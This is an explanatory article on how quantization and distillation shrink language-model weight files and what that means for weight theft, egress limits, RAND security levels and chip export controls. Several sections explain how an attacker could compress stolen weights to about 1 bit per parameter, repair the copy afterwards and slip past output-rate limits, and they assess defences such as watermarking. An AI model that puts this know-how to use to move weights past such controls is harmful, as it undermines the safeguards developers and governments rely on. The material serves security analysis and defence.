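# Model compression and the control of AI proliferation: how quantization and distillation affect weight theft, smuggling and export controls

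## What is being controlled, and why its size matters

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Nearly everything it can do is stored in one large file of numbers. Developers spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to produce those numbers, but anyone who gets the file can copy it for almost nothing. Several of the measures that companies and governments use to stop dangerous AI abilities from spreading therefore rely on the file being slow to move, hard to hide and expensive to run. Model compression, the family of methods for making a model smaller with little loss of ability, makes the file faster to move, easier to hide and cheaper to run.

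### The leak of LLaMA and the making of Alpaca

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion of these numbers each. The licence allowed only noncommercial use, with a focus on research, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023). By 8 March, less than two weeks after the release, the technology site The Verge had reported that the model had leaked online. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American policy research organisation RAND cited this leak and one from the French company Mistral, and counted at least one case, arguably two, in which a leading model had leaked permanently.

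Volunteers then shrank the files. The programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp, free software that stored each number in about 4 bits instead of 16 (quantization) and ran the smallest LLaMA on an ordinary laptop. By 14 March the model was running on an older Pixel 5 phone, as Willison noted in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, though it produced only about three words every four seconds.

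In the same week, a Stanford group showed how cheaply one model could be trained to imitate another. LLaMA could continue a text but had not been trained to follow instructions. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, started with 175 instructions and answers written by people and used them to prompt text-davinci-003, a commercial OpenAI model, for more. This produced 52,000 instructions with answers for less than $500. Training the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them took three hours on eight data-centre chips and cost less than $100. Five of the student authors then compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had produced which, and preferred Alpaca's in 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003's in 89.

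The near-tie is weaker evidence than it looks. The test covered single everyday requests, such as writing emails, and the group conceded that it was limited in scale and variety. Alpaca also seemed to invent facts more often than the model it imitated. The $600 covered only the last step, since Meta had already paid to teach LLaMA language and general knowledge. Alpaca largely took a style of answering from OpenAI's model, so the cheap imitation depended on someone else's strong weights being available.

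The Stanford group published its data and training recipe but withheld the weights while it asked Meta for guidance. It also argued that releasing the weights would add little risk, because the recipe was simple enough for others to follow. Protecting a model's weights does less good once a cheap way to make an equivalent model is public.

### Parameters, weights and bytes

A parameter is one of the numbers that a model learns in training, and the weights are the file holding all of them. Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Three English words come to about four tokens. Inference means running a trained model to produce output. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, whereas the developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access through an interface.

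Many recent models use only some of their parameters to process each token. Such a model, called a mixture of experts, contains many blocks of parameters, the experts, and a small routing component that picks a few of them for each token. It therefore has both a total parameter count and an active one. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on several open-weight models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about 30 billion parameters in total and about 3 billion active. A thief has to copy all of the parameters, even though the arithmetic needed for each token depends on the active count.

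The size of the file follows from a short formula:

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

At 16 bits per parameter, the usual uncompressed figure, a model with one trillion parameters takes up 10¹² × 16 ÷ 8 = 2 × 10¹² bytes, or 2 terabytes (TB). Dividing by 8 converts bits to bytes.

| Total parameters | 16 bits | 4 bits | 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 3.5 GB | 0.9 GB |
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB | 3.75 GB |
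| 1 trillion | 2 TB | 500 GB | 125 GB |

The formula gives two ways to shrink the file. Quantization lowers the number of bits per parameter, and distillation lowers the number of parameters by training a smaller model (the student) on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). The savings multiply, so a student with a tenth of the trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, would fit in 50 GB, a fortieth of the original file size. This arithmetic doesn't show how much of the teacher's ability the compressed student would keep.

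Outsiders rarely know the true size of a closed model. RAND put the weights of frontier models, the most capable of their time, in the terabytes, based on an outside estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4. The copy on a working server may be smaller, because companies commonly compress the models they run by a factor of two or even four, as *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) notes.

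Training has its own rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Each token requires about six operations per parameter: two (a multiplication and an addition) to make the prediction and four to work out how the parameter should change. A trillion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens thus takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. For a mixture of experts, the calculation uses only the active parameters, so a model of the same total size with 50 billion active parameters would need about 6 × 10²⁴, a twentieth as much. The calculation does not include bits per parameter, so quantizing a finished model from 2 TB to 125 GB does not change its training compute.

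### How an ability spreads

Proliferation control here means any measure that keeps a dangerous AI ability from people who do not yet have it, or delays their getting it. The abilities that cause most concern include breaking into computer systems and helping to make biological weapons. RAND concentrated on the weights because using a model takes far less than making one. Reported training costs were $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a developer also needs the data and the methods. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's basic design, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power for inference. RAND estimated that inference cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

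Someone who steals a model's weights gets all of the model's capabilities, without the developer's monitoring or usage limits. Security specialists call the unauthorised removal of the weights file "exfiltration". The thief has to get all or nearly all of the file's bytes out of the building or across a network.

A model can be imitated without moving any of its file. The imitator sends it questions through its ordinary interface, collects the answers and trains another model on them, as the Stanford group did. RAND lists this method, called distillation, among the attacks on weights, whereas Brown and colleagues treat it as a different activity from stealing the file and note that models made this way typically fall well short of the original. Governments still take it seriously. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that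 in September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA said China-based AI companies were using distillation against leading American models.

Once developers publish a model's weights, nobody needs to steal them. The developers also lose control of the weights, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, and RAND saw no further value in securing individual copies after that point. The main thing that can still be controlled is the hardware people use to run the model. Compression weakens that control too, because a smaller model needs less hardware.

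### Controls that depend on size

An egress limit caps how much data may leave a secure computing environment in a given time, so a larger file takes longer to steal. Checks on physical storage, such as searches for drives and bans on personal devices near the servers, work best when storing the weights takes equipment too bulky to hide. Chip export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to certain countries, and constrain buyers most when good models require many such chips. Legal thresholds attach duties to models above a set parameter count or amount of training compute.

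All of these are size-based controls, meaning that their force depends on a model's bytes, parameters, training compute or hardware needs. RAND wrote in 2024 that frontier models were large and would probably grow, and that this made theft "easier to monitor or prevent". In an example from Rinberg and colleagues, a thief could extract a 1 TB model in about one day from a server that sends out 1,000 GB a day. If the model were a quarter of the size, the theft would take about six hours.

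A model's size does not protect the ideas used to build it. Training methods and design know-how are found in source code, documents and people's heads, and some can pass to a rival in a short conversation or a glance at a screen, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) stresses. Size also matters little for interface restrictions, which limit who may query a model and how many queries they may make.

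### RAND's five security levels

Discussions of weight theft usually use the security levels (SLs) from RAND's 2024 report. RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways of getting at weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins. It sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defined a security level for each class. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

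| Level | What it should withstand | Some measures that RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access logs; sensitive data stay inside the organisation |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professional hackers | Weights only on servers; monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Software interfaces that hinder copying; sweeps for unauthorised devices |
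| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Limits on output rate, enforced in hardware; no devices near the weights |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation; rigorous device inspections |

Output limits and the strictest device rules benefit most from a large model file, and they first appear at the security levels designed for state attackers. Experts disagreed most about these upper levels, with opinions ranging from the view that SL3 measures would suffice against everyone to the view that no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. There was little dispute about SL1 and SL2. RAND offered the levels as rough benchmarks, not as a compliance standard.

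Companies have adopted the scale, at least on paper. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends security roughly in line with SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do, but AI Lab Watch, a site that follows AI companies' safety practices, found no details that would make the plans credible. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 on security reviews that put both companies at or just below SL3. The ratings came from two unnamed people, and Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But the ratings are consistent with Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026, which put sophisticated insiders, and state attackers with new and unknown exploits, outside the scope of its current safeguards and said that no frontier developer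 met the standard of protecting against them.

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that works with engineers from leading AI companies, wants it to be within reach by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft of a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is designed to withstand attackers with the equivalent of a thousand experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Under the draft, the most sensitive weights stay in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of a network that has no outside connection. A physical limit on the data leaving each enclave is meant to stop the weights from getting out "even if other security measures fail", and larger transfers must use encrypted storage devices.

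That last line of defence depends on the size of the file. If engineers set the limit for a 2 TB model, an attacker who first compresses the weights to 125 GB needs only a sixteenth of the time to extract them.

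## Quantization: storing each parameter in fewer bits

### Rounding to a grid

A 16-bit number has 65,536 possible values, and a 4-bit number has 16. Quantization moves each parameter to the nearest point on a coarse grid and stores only the position of that point. The simplest method splits the parameters into groups and computes a scale for each group, which is the distance between neighbouring grid points:

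s = largest absolute value in the group ÷ (2^(b−1) − 1)

Here b is the number of bits per parameter. For each parameter w, the file holds the integer round(w ÷ s). The software that runs the model multiplies this integer by s to recover an approximate value.

For example, a group of four parameters might have the values 0.70, −0.31, 0.12 and −0.04. At 4 bits the scale is 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.10, and at 2 bits it is 0.70 ÷ 1 = 0.70.

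| Original | Integer at 4 bits | Recovered value | Integer at 2 bits | Recovered value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 |
| −0.31 | −3 | −0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 4 bits, no parameter changes by more than 0.04. At 2 bits, three of the four become zero, and the sum of the squared errors is 0.1121, about 53 times the 0.0021 at 4 bits.

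This 2-bit grid also wastes space, because two bits can encode four values and the formula uses only −1, 0 and 1. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a grid that need not be centred on zero. Its scale is the group's full range divided by 2^b − 1, which is 1.01 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.34 in the example. A second stored number shifts the grid so that its four points are −0.34, 0, 0.34 and 0.67. The squared error falls to about 0.017, less than a sixth of the previous figure.

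The scales also take up space in the file. One 16-bit scale for every four parameters would add 4 bits per parameter and double the size of a 4-bit file. Liu and colleagues used groups of 128, which reduces the overhead to 16 ÷ 128 = 0.125 bits per parameter. MXFP4, a 4-bit format that some of the largest open-weight models now use, has blocks of 32 parameters. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on a small decision model, describes each block as sharing one 8-bit scale, which must be a power of two. This adds 8 ÷ 32 = 0.25 bits per parameter, so a "4-bit" parameter takes up 4.25 bits and a trillion of them take up 531 GB instead of 500 GB.

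### Outliers, error compensation and codebooks

A single large parameter makes the grid too coarse for the others in its group. If the first parameter in the example were 7.0 instead of 0.70, the 4-bit scale would be 1.0 and the other three would all round to zero. Smaller groups limit how many parameters are affected but need more scales.

Other methods deal with outliers directly. *GSQ* (Dadgarnia, Tabesh and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. One early method, LLM.int8(), converts 99.9% of the values to 8 bits and leaves the outliers at 16. AWQ runs the model on sample text to find the small set of weights that matter most, and protects those. Newer methods multiply the weights by a rotation matrix, which spreads each extreme value across many parameters. This makes 4-bit storage nearly lossless.

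Rounding every parameter to its nearest grid point is also not always best for the model. A layer's output is a sum of many parameters multiplied by their inputs, so errors in different parameters can add up or cancel out. Suppose two parameters are both 0.14, the grid points are multiples of 0.10, and both inputs equal 1. The exact output is 0.28, but rounding each parameter separately gives 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20, an error of 0.08. A method that compensates for errors rounds the first parameter to 0.10, adds the missing 0.04 to the second, and rounds the resulting 0.18 to 0.20. The output is then 0.30, an error of 0.02, even though the second parameter has moved further from its original value. GPTQ, one of the most widely used methods, works this way, using sample inputs to calculate the adjustments.

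Methods that store each parameter separately run into what Dadgarnia and colleagues call an "error wall" at about 3 to 4 bits. Codebook methods can go lower by encoding several parameters together. The file contains a list of typical patterns, called the codebook, and records the position of the best-fitting pattern for each group of parameters. If the codebook has 65,536 patterns, each position takes 16 bits, so a group of eight parameters uses 2 bits per parameter. With 256 patterns, the position takes 8 bits, or 1 bit per parameter. AQLM, a leading codebook method, adds together patterns from several codebooks, which gives many more combinations from the same lists.

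Codebook files are harder to produce, especially for very large models, and run only slightly faster than uncompressed ones. Dadgarnia and colleagues therefore tried to get similar accuracy from an ordinary grid. Their method, GSQ, learns which grid point each parameter should take instead of choosing the nearest. On two Llama 3.1 models at 2 bits, it beat the best earlier grid method by more than 4 points on average and came within 2 points of QTIP, the strongest codebook-style method in their comparison. They also applied it to Kimi-K2.5, a mixture of experts with a trillion parameters, so good low-bit compression of the largest models no longer requires the most complicated tools.

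### Training with quantization in the loop

The methods so far all start from a finished model, but a developer can also let the model adapt to the grid during training. In quantization-aware training, the model makes its predictions with rounded parameters while the training software keeps an unrounded copy of each one. A tiny change in a parameter usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the software gets no signal about which way to move it. The software usually gets around this by ignoring the rounding when it calculates the correction, then applying that correction to the unrounded copy. Once enough small corrections have accumulated, the rounded value jumps to the next grid point.

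*Right On Q* (Zheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of this to reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Earlier methods trained the quantized model on fixed texts, but the model makes small errors as it writes, and its output moves further from those texts. A 2-bit copy of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, repeated itself in 6.7% of the first 4,000 tokens of its answers and in 21.1% of those beyond 8,000. Zheng and colleagues instead had the quantized model write its own answers and used the original model to correct its predictions at every token. After 100 training steps, repetition fell to about 1% throughout the answers.

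### What is lost at 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits

At 8 bits, the loss of accuracy is negligible. Liu and colleagues tested reasoning models with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters on mathematics, science and programming. With the best 8-bit method, every model's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, even when they quantized the intermediate values of the calculation as well as the weights.

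Storing only the weights at 4 bits reduces performance only slightly more. With the best 4-bit method, results for four models based on Alibaba's Qwen ranged from a gain of 0.6 points to a loss of 1.6. At 3 bits, the models lost between 2.8 and 10.7 points, and the smallest model lost the most.

The choice of quantization method matters more at lower bit widths. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on Qwen3-30B. At 4 bits, every method lost less than a point on the average of six reasoning tests. At 3 bits, GPTQ lost 0.1 points, AWQ lost 6.4 and HQQ lost 10.4. Each test had 100 questions or fewer, so differences of a point or two could be chance, but the spread at 3 bits is far too wide for that.

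Zheng and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B show where quantization reduces performance. The first two columns for compressed models come from their own training method, and the last comes from GPTQ, which does no retraining.

| Test | 16 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits, GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school-level word problems) | 95.7 | 95.2 | 93.5 | 1.3 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 87.4 | 85.6 | 78.8 | 6.4 |
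| LiveCodeBench (competitive programming) | 73.6 | 69.2 | 55.0 | 0.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.9 | 55.4 | 43.4 | 6.2 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 71.9 | 67.0 | 44.1 | 0.0 |
| Average of nine tests | 81.8 | 79.2 | 70.7 | 2.9 |

At 2 bits the retrained model lost 2 points on school mathematics and 28 on competition mathematics. Errors have more room to accumulate in long answers. If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes a 20-step answer 98% of the time and a 1,000-step answer 37% of the time. At 99.8% per step, those figures fall to 96% and 14%. Real models can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so this only illustrates the direction of the effect, but it is still a good reason to distrust claims of lossless compression based on short tests. The abilities that worry governments most, such as carrying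 out a cyberattack from start to finish, involve long chains of steps.

Quantization errors can also make a model write more tokens before answering, which takes more time. Lian and colleagues found that at 4 bits, the better methods made Qwen3-30B's reasoning 4% to 14% longer. At 3 bits the increase was 19% to 60%, and for the much smaller Qwen3-4B it reached 292% with the worst method. Liu and colleagues had found no increase as long as the model stayed accurate, but they also saw longer answers at very low precision. Someone running a heavily compressed model may therefore save memory but lose part of that benefit to longer calculations.

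Larger models tolerate quantization better. At 2 bits, Zheng and colleagues' method lowered the average score of Qwen3-1.7B by 22 points and that of Qwen3-8B by 11. For a given file size, a heavily quantized large model usually performs better than a small one at full precision. Liu and colleagues found that two 32-billion-parameter models at 3 bits, each about 14.5 GB, scored about 17 points higher on programming than a 7-billion-parameter model of the same file size at 16 bits.

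Tests on the very largest models are fewer and easier. In *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts*, Lee, Lee and Alistarh (2026) converted the experts of Kimi-K2.5 to NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format, and the model kept 99.4% of its average score on six standard tests. Because the released model already stored its weights in another 4-bit format, this is little evidence of how much a model loses when it goes from 16 bits to 4. Qwen3.5-397B kept 98.4%, but its score on school mathematics fell from 85.1 to 78.9. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) shows the same pattern in a large model tested in Korean and English. Moving from 8 bits to 4 cut the memory needed to run the model from 646 GB to 370 GB and preserved 99.0% of the average score, with the largest drops on the two mathematics tests.

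Lee and colleagues compressed the models further by setting half of the expert weights to zero. The file then stores only the remaining weights, their positions, and the scales, which together take roughly 2.6 bits per original parameter. With weights optimised for this format, Kimi-K2.5 kept 96.1% of its score and Qwen3.5-397B kept 93.7%.

### Why heavily trained models lose more

Two papers from 2024 suggested that quantization would work less well as developers trained models on more data. In the experiments for *Scaling Laws for Precision*, the damage from quantizing a finished model grew with the amount of training data at every model size, and grew exponentially as the number of bits fell. The suggested reason is that a model trained on more data packs more information into its weights, so the same rounding error destroys more of it. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* reached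 a similar conclusion from more than 1,500 quantized checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), and questioned whether low-bit quantization would be of much use for models trained on 100 trillion tokens.

That forecast was a long extrapolation from training runs of at most 300 billion tokens, less than a three-hundredth of the amount in question. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, offered a different explanation. They followed six families of open models during training, some for up to 15 trillion tokens, and quantized the checkpoints to 3 and 4 bits. In the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, the damage from quantization stayed roughly constant over trillions of tokens. It jumped only near the end, when the developers lowered the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the parameters.

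To separate the two causes, they trained small models on between 10 billion and 100 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate at different points. After the rate was lowered, quantization damaged all the models about equally, regardless of how much data they were trained on. They also reran part of the earlier experiments with a different learning-rate schedule. With that schedule, the damage no longer grew with the amount of training data in a 160-million-parameter model, although it still grew slowly in a 70-million-parameter model.

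Both explanations fit the fact that a finished model is harder to quantize than a half-trained one. They differ on whether the next generation, trained on more data, will be harder to compress than the current one. The evidence for the learning-rate explanation covers far longer training runs, so it would be unwise to expect larger datasets to protect future weights. The training method can also matter. Liu and colleagues quantized two models of the same size to 3 bits. QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), lost 15 points on competition mathematics, while a model that had learned from another model's answers lost 10.

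### The files that developers release

The largest open-weight models now come quantized. In July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, which has one trillion parameters and a download size of 958.5 GB (Willison 2025, *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*). That is close to 8 bits per parameter. Lee and colleagues report that its successor, Kimi-K2.5, has the same number of parameters and a 4-bit file of about 595 GB. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 TB (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). K3 has nearly three times as many parameters as K2, but its file is only 63% larger.

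Kimi K3's file averages about 4.5 bits per parameter because Moonshot did not quantize everything. According to hudabey's *Kimi K3 GGUF*, a converted copy on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, 2.72 trillion of the parameters are in experts stored as MXFP4. At 4.25 bits each, these parameters take up about 1.45 TB. The inventory in *Kimi-K3-W4AFP8*, another converted copy, shows that the remaining parts, including the attention layers that relate tokens to one another, are not in 4-bit form. They contain few parameters and take up only about 0.11 TB.

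No higher-precision version of the model exists to download. A user hoping for a 16-bit release learned in *BF16 when?*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, that Moonshot had used quantization-aware training from the fine-tuning stage onward. At 16 bits, the model would fill 5.6 TB. Moonshot released the weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November 2026 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The successor's page also lists 2.8 trillion parameters.

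Volunteers have compressed Kimi K3 much further. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* stores the experts at 2.5 bits, or about 850 GB. qtum's *Kimi-K3-GGUF* offers a copy of about 580 GB, less than 1.7 bits per parameter, and one of about 540 GB that leaves out 64 of the 896 experts. The smaller copy predicts sample text almost as well as the larger one, with a difference within the margin of error. But that test measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, and Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that long reasoning suffers much more at such low precision.

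### Lossless compression

Every method so far changes the model. Lossless compression, the kind ZIP files use, restores every bit exactly but saves much less space. *Unweight* (Galicer, Nikulin and Branch) describes a system that the internet company Cloudflare built for its own servers. The system makes models 15% to 22% smaller.

The saving comes from the way computers store 16-bit numbers. BF16, the usual format for AI models, uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the rough size of the number, as a power of two) and seven for the precise value within that range. The signs and precise values look like random data, so they can't be compressed. The exponents are far more predictable because most weights in a trained model have similar magnitudes. In a typical layer, 16 of the 256 possible exponents cover more than 99% of the weights. *Unweight* (Nikulin, 2026), the accompanying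 technical report, puts the information in the exponent at about 2.6 bits. A perfect compressor would therefore need 1 + 7 + 2.6 = 10.6 bits per weight instead of 16, a saving of 34%.

Cloudflare compresses only one type of layer, which contains about two thirds of a model's parameters, and two thirds of 34% is close to the 22% saving it achieved. The 22% applies to files sent between data centres. When the test model, Llama 3.1 8B, was in use, the saving was about 13%, and unpacking the weights cut the output rate by 30% to 40%. The method would shrink a 2 TB file to about 1.56 TB. It would do much less for a file already quantized to 4 bits, because the weights no longer have 8-bit exponents to compress. A thief who wants a copy ten times smaller has to accept some damage to the model.

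### Compressing a copy that can be repaired later

Most quantization research aims to produce a model that works as soon as someone loads it, but a thief does not need that. Brown and colleagues pointed out that a stolen copy only has to contain enough of the original for further training to restore the rest, and the thief can do this training after the theft on their own computers. They combined a codebook method with such training and tested it on two small open-weight models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, using MMLU, a broad test with four choices per question. Guessing scores about 25% on MMLU, and the uncompressed models score 56.5% and 70.5%.

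| Model | Bits per parameter | Times smaller than 16 bits | MMLU after repair | MMLU with AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 7.9 | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 13.9 | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 27.6 | 48.4 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5.3 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7.1 | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.52 | 10.5 | 48.5 | 34.0 |

At 1.15 bits, AQLM does no better than guessing on the smaller model, while the repaired copy loses only 1.6 points. The repair used a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the 7 trillion in the model's original training. Brown and colleagues gave the same training to a model with random weights, and its score stayed at 25.6. The repaired copy's abilities therefore came from the compressed weights and not from the repair data.

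The results for the larger model are less alarming. At about 3 and 2.3 bits, the new method and AQLM score within a point of each other, and repair brings a clear advantage only at 1.5 bits. Even then the score falls by 22 points, nearly half of the model's margin over guessing. Brown and colleagues repaired this model with only 50 million tokens, a twentieth of what they used for the smaller one. More training might have recovered more of the score, though no experiment shows that it would.

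MMLU mostly tests knowledge in short answers, the kind of task that compression harms least. The 1.15-bit copy of Qwen2-1.5B was noticeably worse than the original at predicting ordinary web text. Its log loss, a measure of error, rose from 3.28 to 3.69, which means about 50% more uncertainty about each token. The study did not test competition mathematics, long programming tasks or hacking. The best 2-bit results for such tasks, those of Zheng and colleagues, relied on the full original model as a teacher, which a thief with only the damaged copy would not have. Public text may also be a poor substitute for the private data and methods that leading developers use to train their models to reason.

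If a repair of the same proportions did work on a leading model, compute would not be an obstacle. The repair would take about one seven-thousandth of the original training compute, or under 10²¹ operations for the trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model in the earlier example.

### How strong is the claim of 16 to 100 times?

*How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, an early version of the work by Brown and Mazeika, claimed compression of up to 16 times with minimal trade-offs. The 2026 paper raises this to between 16 and 100 times, but its own scores support only about 14 times, since the best result with a small loss is at 1.15 bits per parameter, down from 16. At 0.58 bits the file is nearly 28 times smaller, but the model loses 8 points. The paper's estimates of how long a theft would take assume 32-fold compression, or 0.5 bits per parameter, which is fewer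 bits than in any version for which it gives an MMLU score.

The upper end of the claim comes from Llama-3-70B. Brown and colleagues compressed its weights to 0.1 bits per parameter, 160 times smaller than the original, and found that they still differed very little from the original weights. They measured the average squared difference between the two sets of weights and did not run a full evaluation of the model. As GPTQ's approach shows, a model's behaviour depends on the errors in its outputs, and a small error in the weights does not guarantee a small error in the outputs. The average squared difference also depends on how large the original weights are. Replacing every weight with zero gives an error equal to the average squared weight, so if a model's weights were all close to zero, the error would be small even if compression had destroyed the model.

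Information theory gives another reason for caution. If parameters were independent draws from a bell curve, no method using R bits per parameter could reduce the average squared error below 2^(−2R) times their variance, a measure of how widely they spread. This limit is 6% of the variance at 2 bits, 20% at 1.15 bits and 87% at 0.1 bits. Real weights have some structure, so a good method can beat the limit, but Cloudflare's finding that signs and precise values look random suggests that much of each weight can't be compressed without loss. To preserve Llama-3-70B at 0.1 bits, a method would have to find far more structure than anyone has yet demonstrated in a working model.

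Larger models may well withstand compression better than the small Qwen models did. Within Pythia, a family of research models of different sizes, Brown and colleagues found that larger models had less error in their weights at a given number of bits, and Zheng and colleagues saw the same trend in test scores at 2 and 3 bits. The 100-fold figure is therefore a conjecture about large models that nobody has tested by using one.

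The headline reduction is measured from a 16-bit original, but the copy on a working server may already be at 4 bits. Going from 4 bits to 1.15 shrinks the file only about 3.5 times, from 500 GB to about 144 GB for a trillion parameters. In that case, most of the total reduction would come from the developer's own quantization, so anyone setting a security limit needs to start from the compressed size.

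### Making weights harder to shrink or easier to trace

Brown and colleagues also tested whether developers could train weights to resist compression. Codebooks work best when groups of weights resemble one another, so the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B further with a penalty for correlations between the rows of each weight matrix, to make the weights look more random. After 100 million tokens, the number of bits needed for a given error had risen by 3% to 10%. Even a 10% increase would raise 1.15 bits per parameter to only about 1.27, so a transfer that took ten days would take eleven. The defence also makes the model harder for its own developer to quantize, and therefore more expensive to run.

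They also examined transforming the weights at regular intervals so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together, but concluded that an attacker could get around this.

In the third defence, forensic watermarking, the developer changes selected weights very slightly to hide a short message, such as the time and the server from which the copy came. This does not make theft harder, but if the weights turn up elsewhere, the developer can read the message, prove where they came from and look for the leak. Adding the message to a layer took a tenth of a second, so each server's copy could carry its own message. In the test, all 128 bits of the message survived further training on 1.2 million tokens.

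That training was about a thousandth of the amount Brown and colleagues used to repair their compressed Qwen2-1.5B. The watermark experiment also did not include compression to 1 bit per parameter, which a thief following the paper's scenario would do first. Brown and colleagues did not test whether someone who knew about the watermark could deliberately remove it. A developer also needs access to the stolen weights to read the watermark, and a government or criminal group using them in secret would have no reason to publish them.

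## Distillation: getting the same skill from fewer parameters

Distillation reduces the number of parameters rather than the space each one takes up. A student with a tenth of its teacher's parameters also needs only about a tenth of the arithmetic per token, unless either model is a mixture of experts. However, someone has to pay for a training run to produce the student.

### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

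A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Ordinary training tries to reduce a number called the loss, which is −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next in the text. How the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong tokens does not affect the loss.

A teacher's probabilities contain more information. Suppose the text is "She poured the tea into a cup" and the last word has only three candidates.

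| Candidate | Teacher | Student | Teacher, temperature 2 | Student, temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.790 | 0.500 | 0.615 | 0.417 |
| mug | 0.198 | 0.320 | 0.308 | 0.333 |
| shoe | 0.012 | 0.180 | 0.077 | 0.250 |

The student's ordinary loss is −ln(0.5) = 0.69. Training on this loss pushes down each wrong token in proportion to its probability, so it pushes "mug" down harder than "shoe". When the teacher's probabilities are the target, the push is instead proportional to how far the student's probability exceeds the teacher's. That excess is 0.12 for "mug" and 0.17 for "shoe", so training now pushes "shoe" down harder, and the student learns that "mug" is a plausible answer.

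The usual measure of the distance between the two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p ÷ q)

Here p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. D is zero when the two models give every token the same probability, and 0.23 in the example.

Many recipes also soften both sets of probabilities. A model first computes a raw score for each token and then converts the scores into probabilities. Dividing the scores by a temperature T before the conversion makes the probabilities more even. At T = 2, this amounts to taking the square root of each probability and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. The teacher's figure for "shoe" rises from 1.2% to 7.7%, so its opinions about unlikely tokens count for more. The full loss combines the correct answer with the divergence:

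loss = α × (−ln q) + (1 − α) × T² × D

In the first term, q is the student's unsoftened probability for the correct token. The factor T² makes up for the weaker training signal at higher temperatures, and α weights the two terms. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026), a study of small language models, used α = 0.5 and T = 2, with the averaged scores of two teachers as the target. With the same settings and the single teacher in the table, D is 0.125 and the loss is 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.5 × 4 × 0.125 = 0.60.

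Distilling large language models may not require a raised temperature or a correct-answer term. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) got their best student models at a temperature of 1. Dropping the correct-answer term gave results statistically similar to those from the best mixture of correct answers and teacher outputs.

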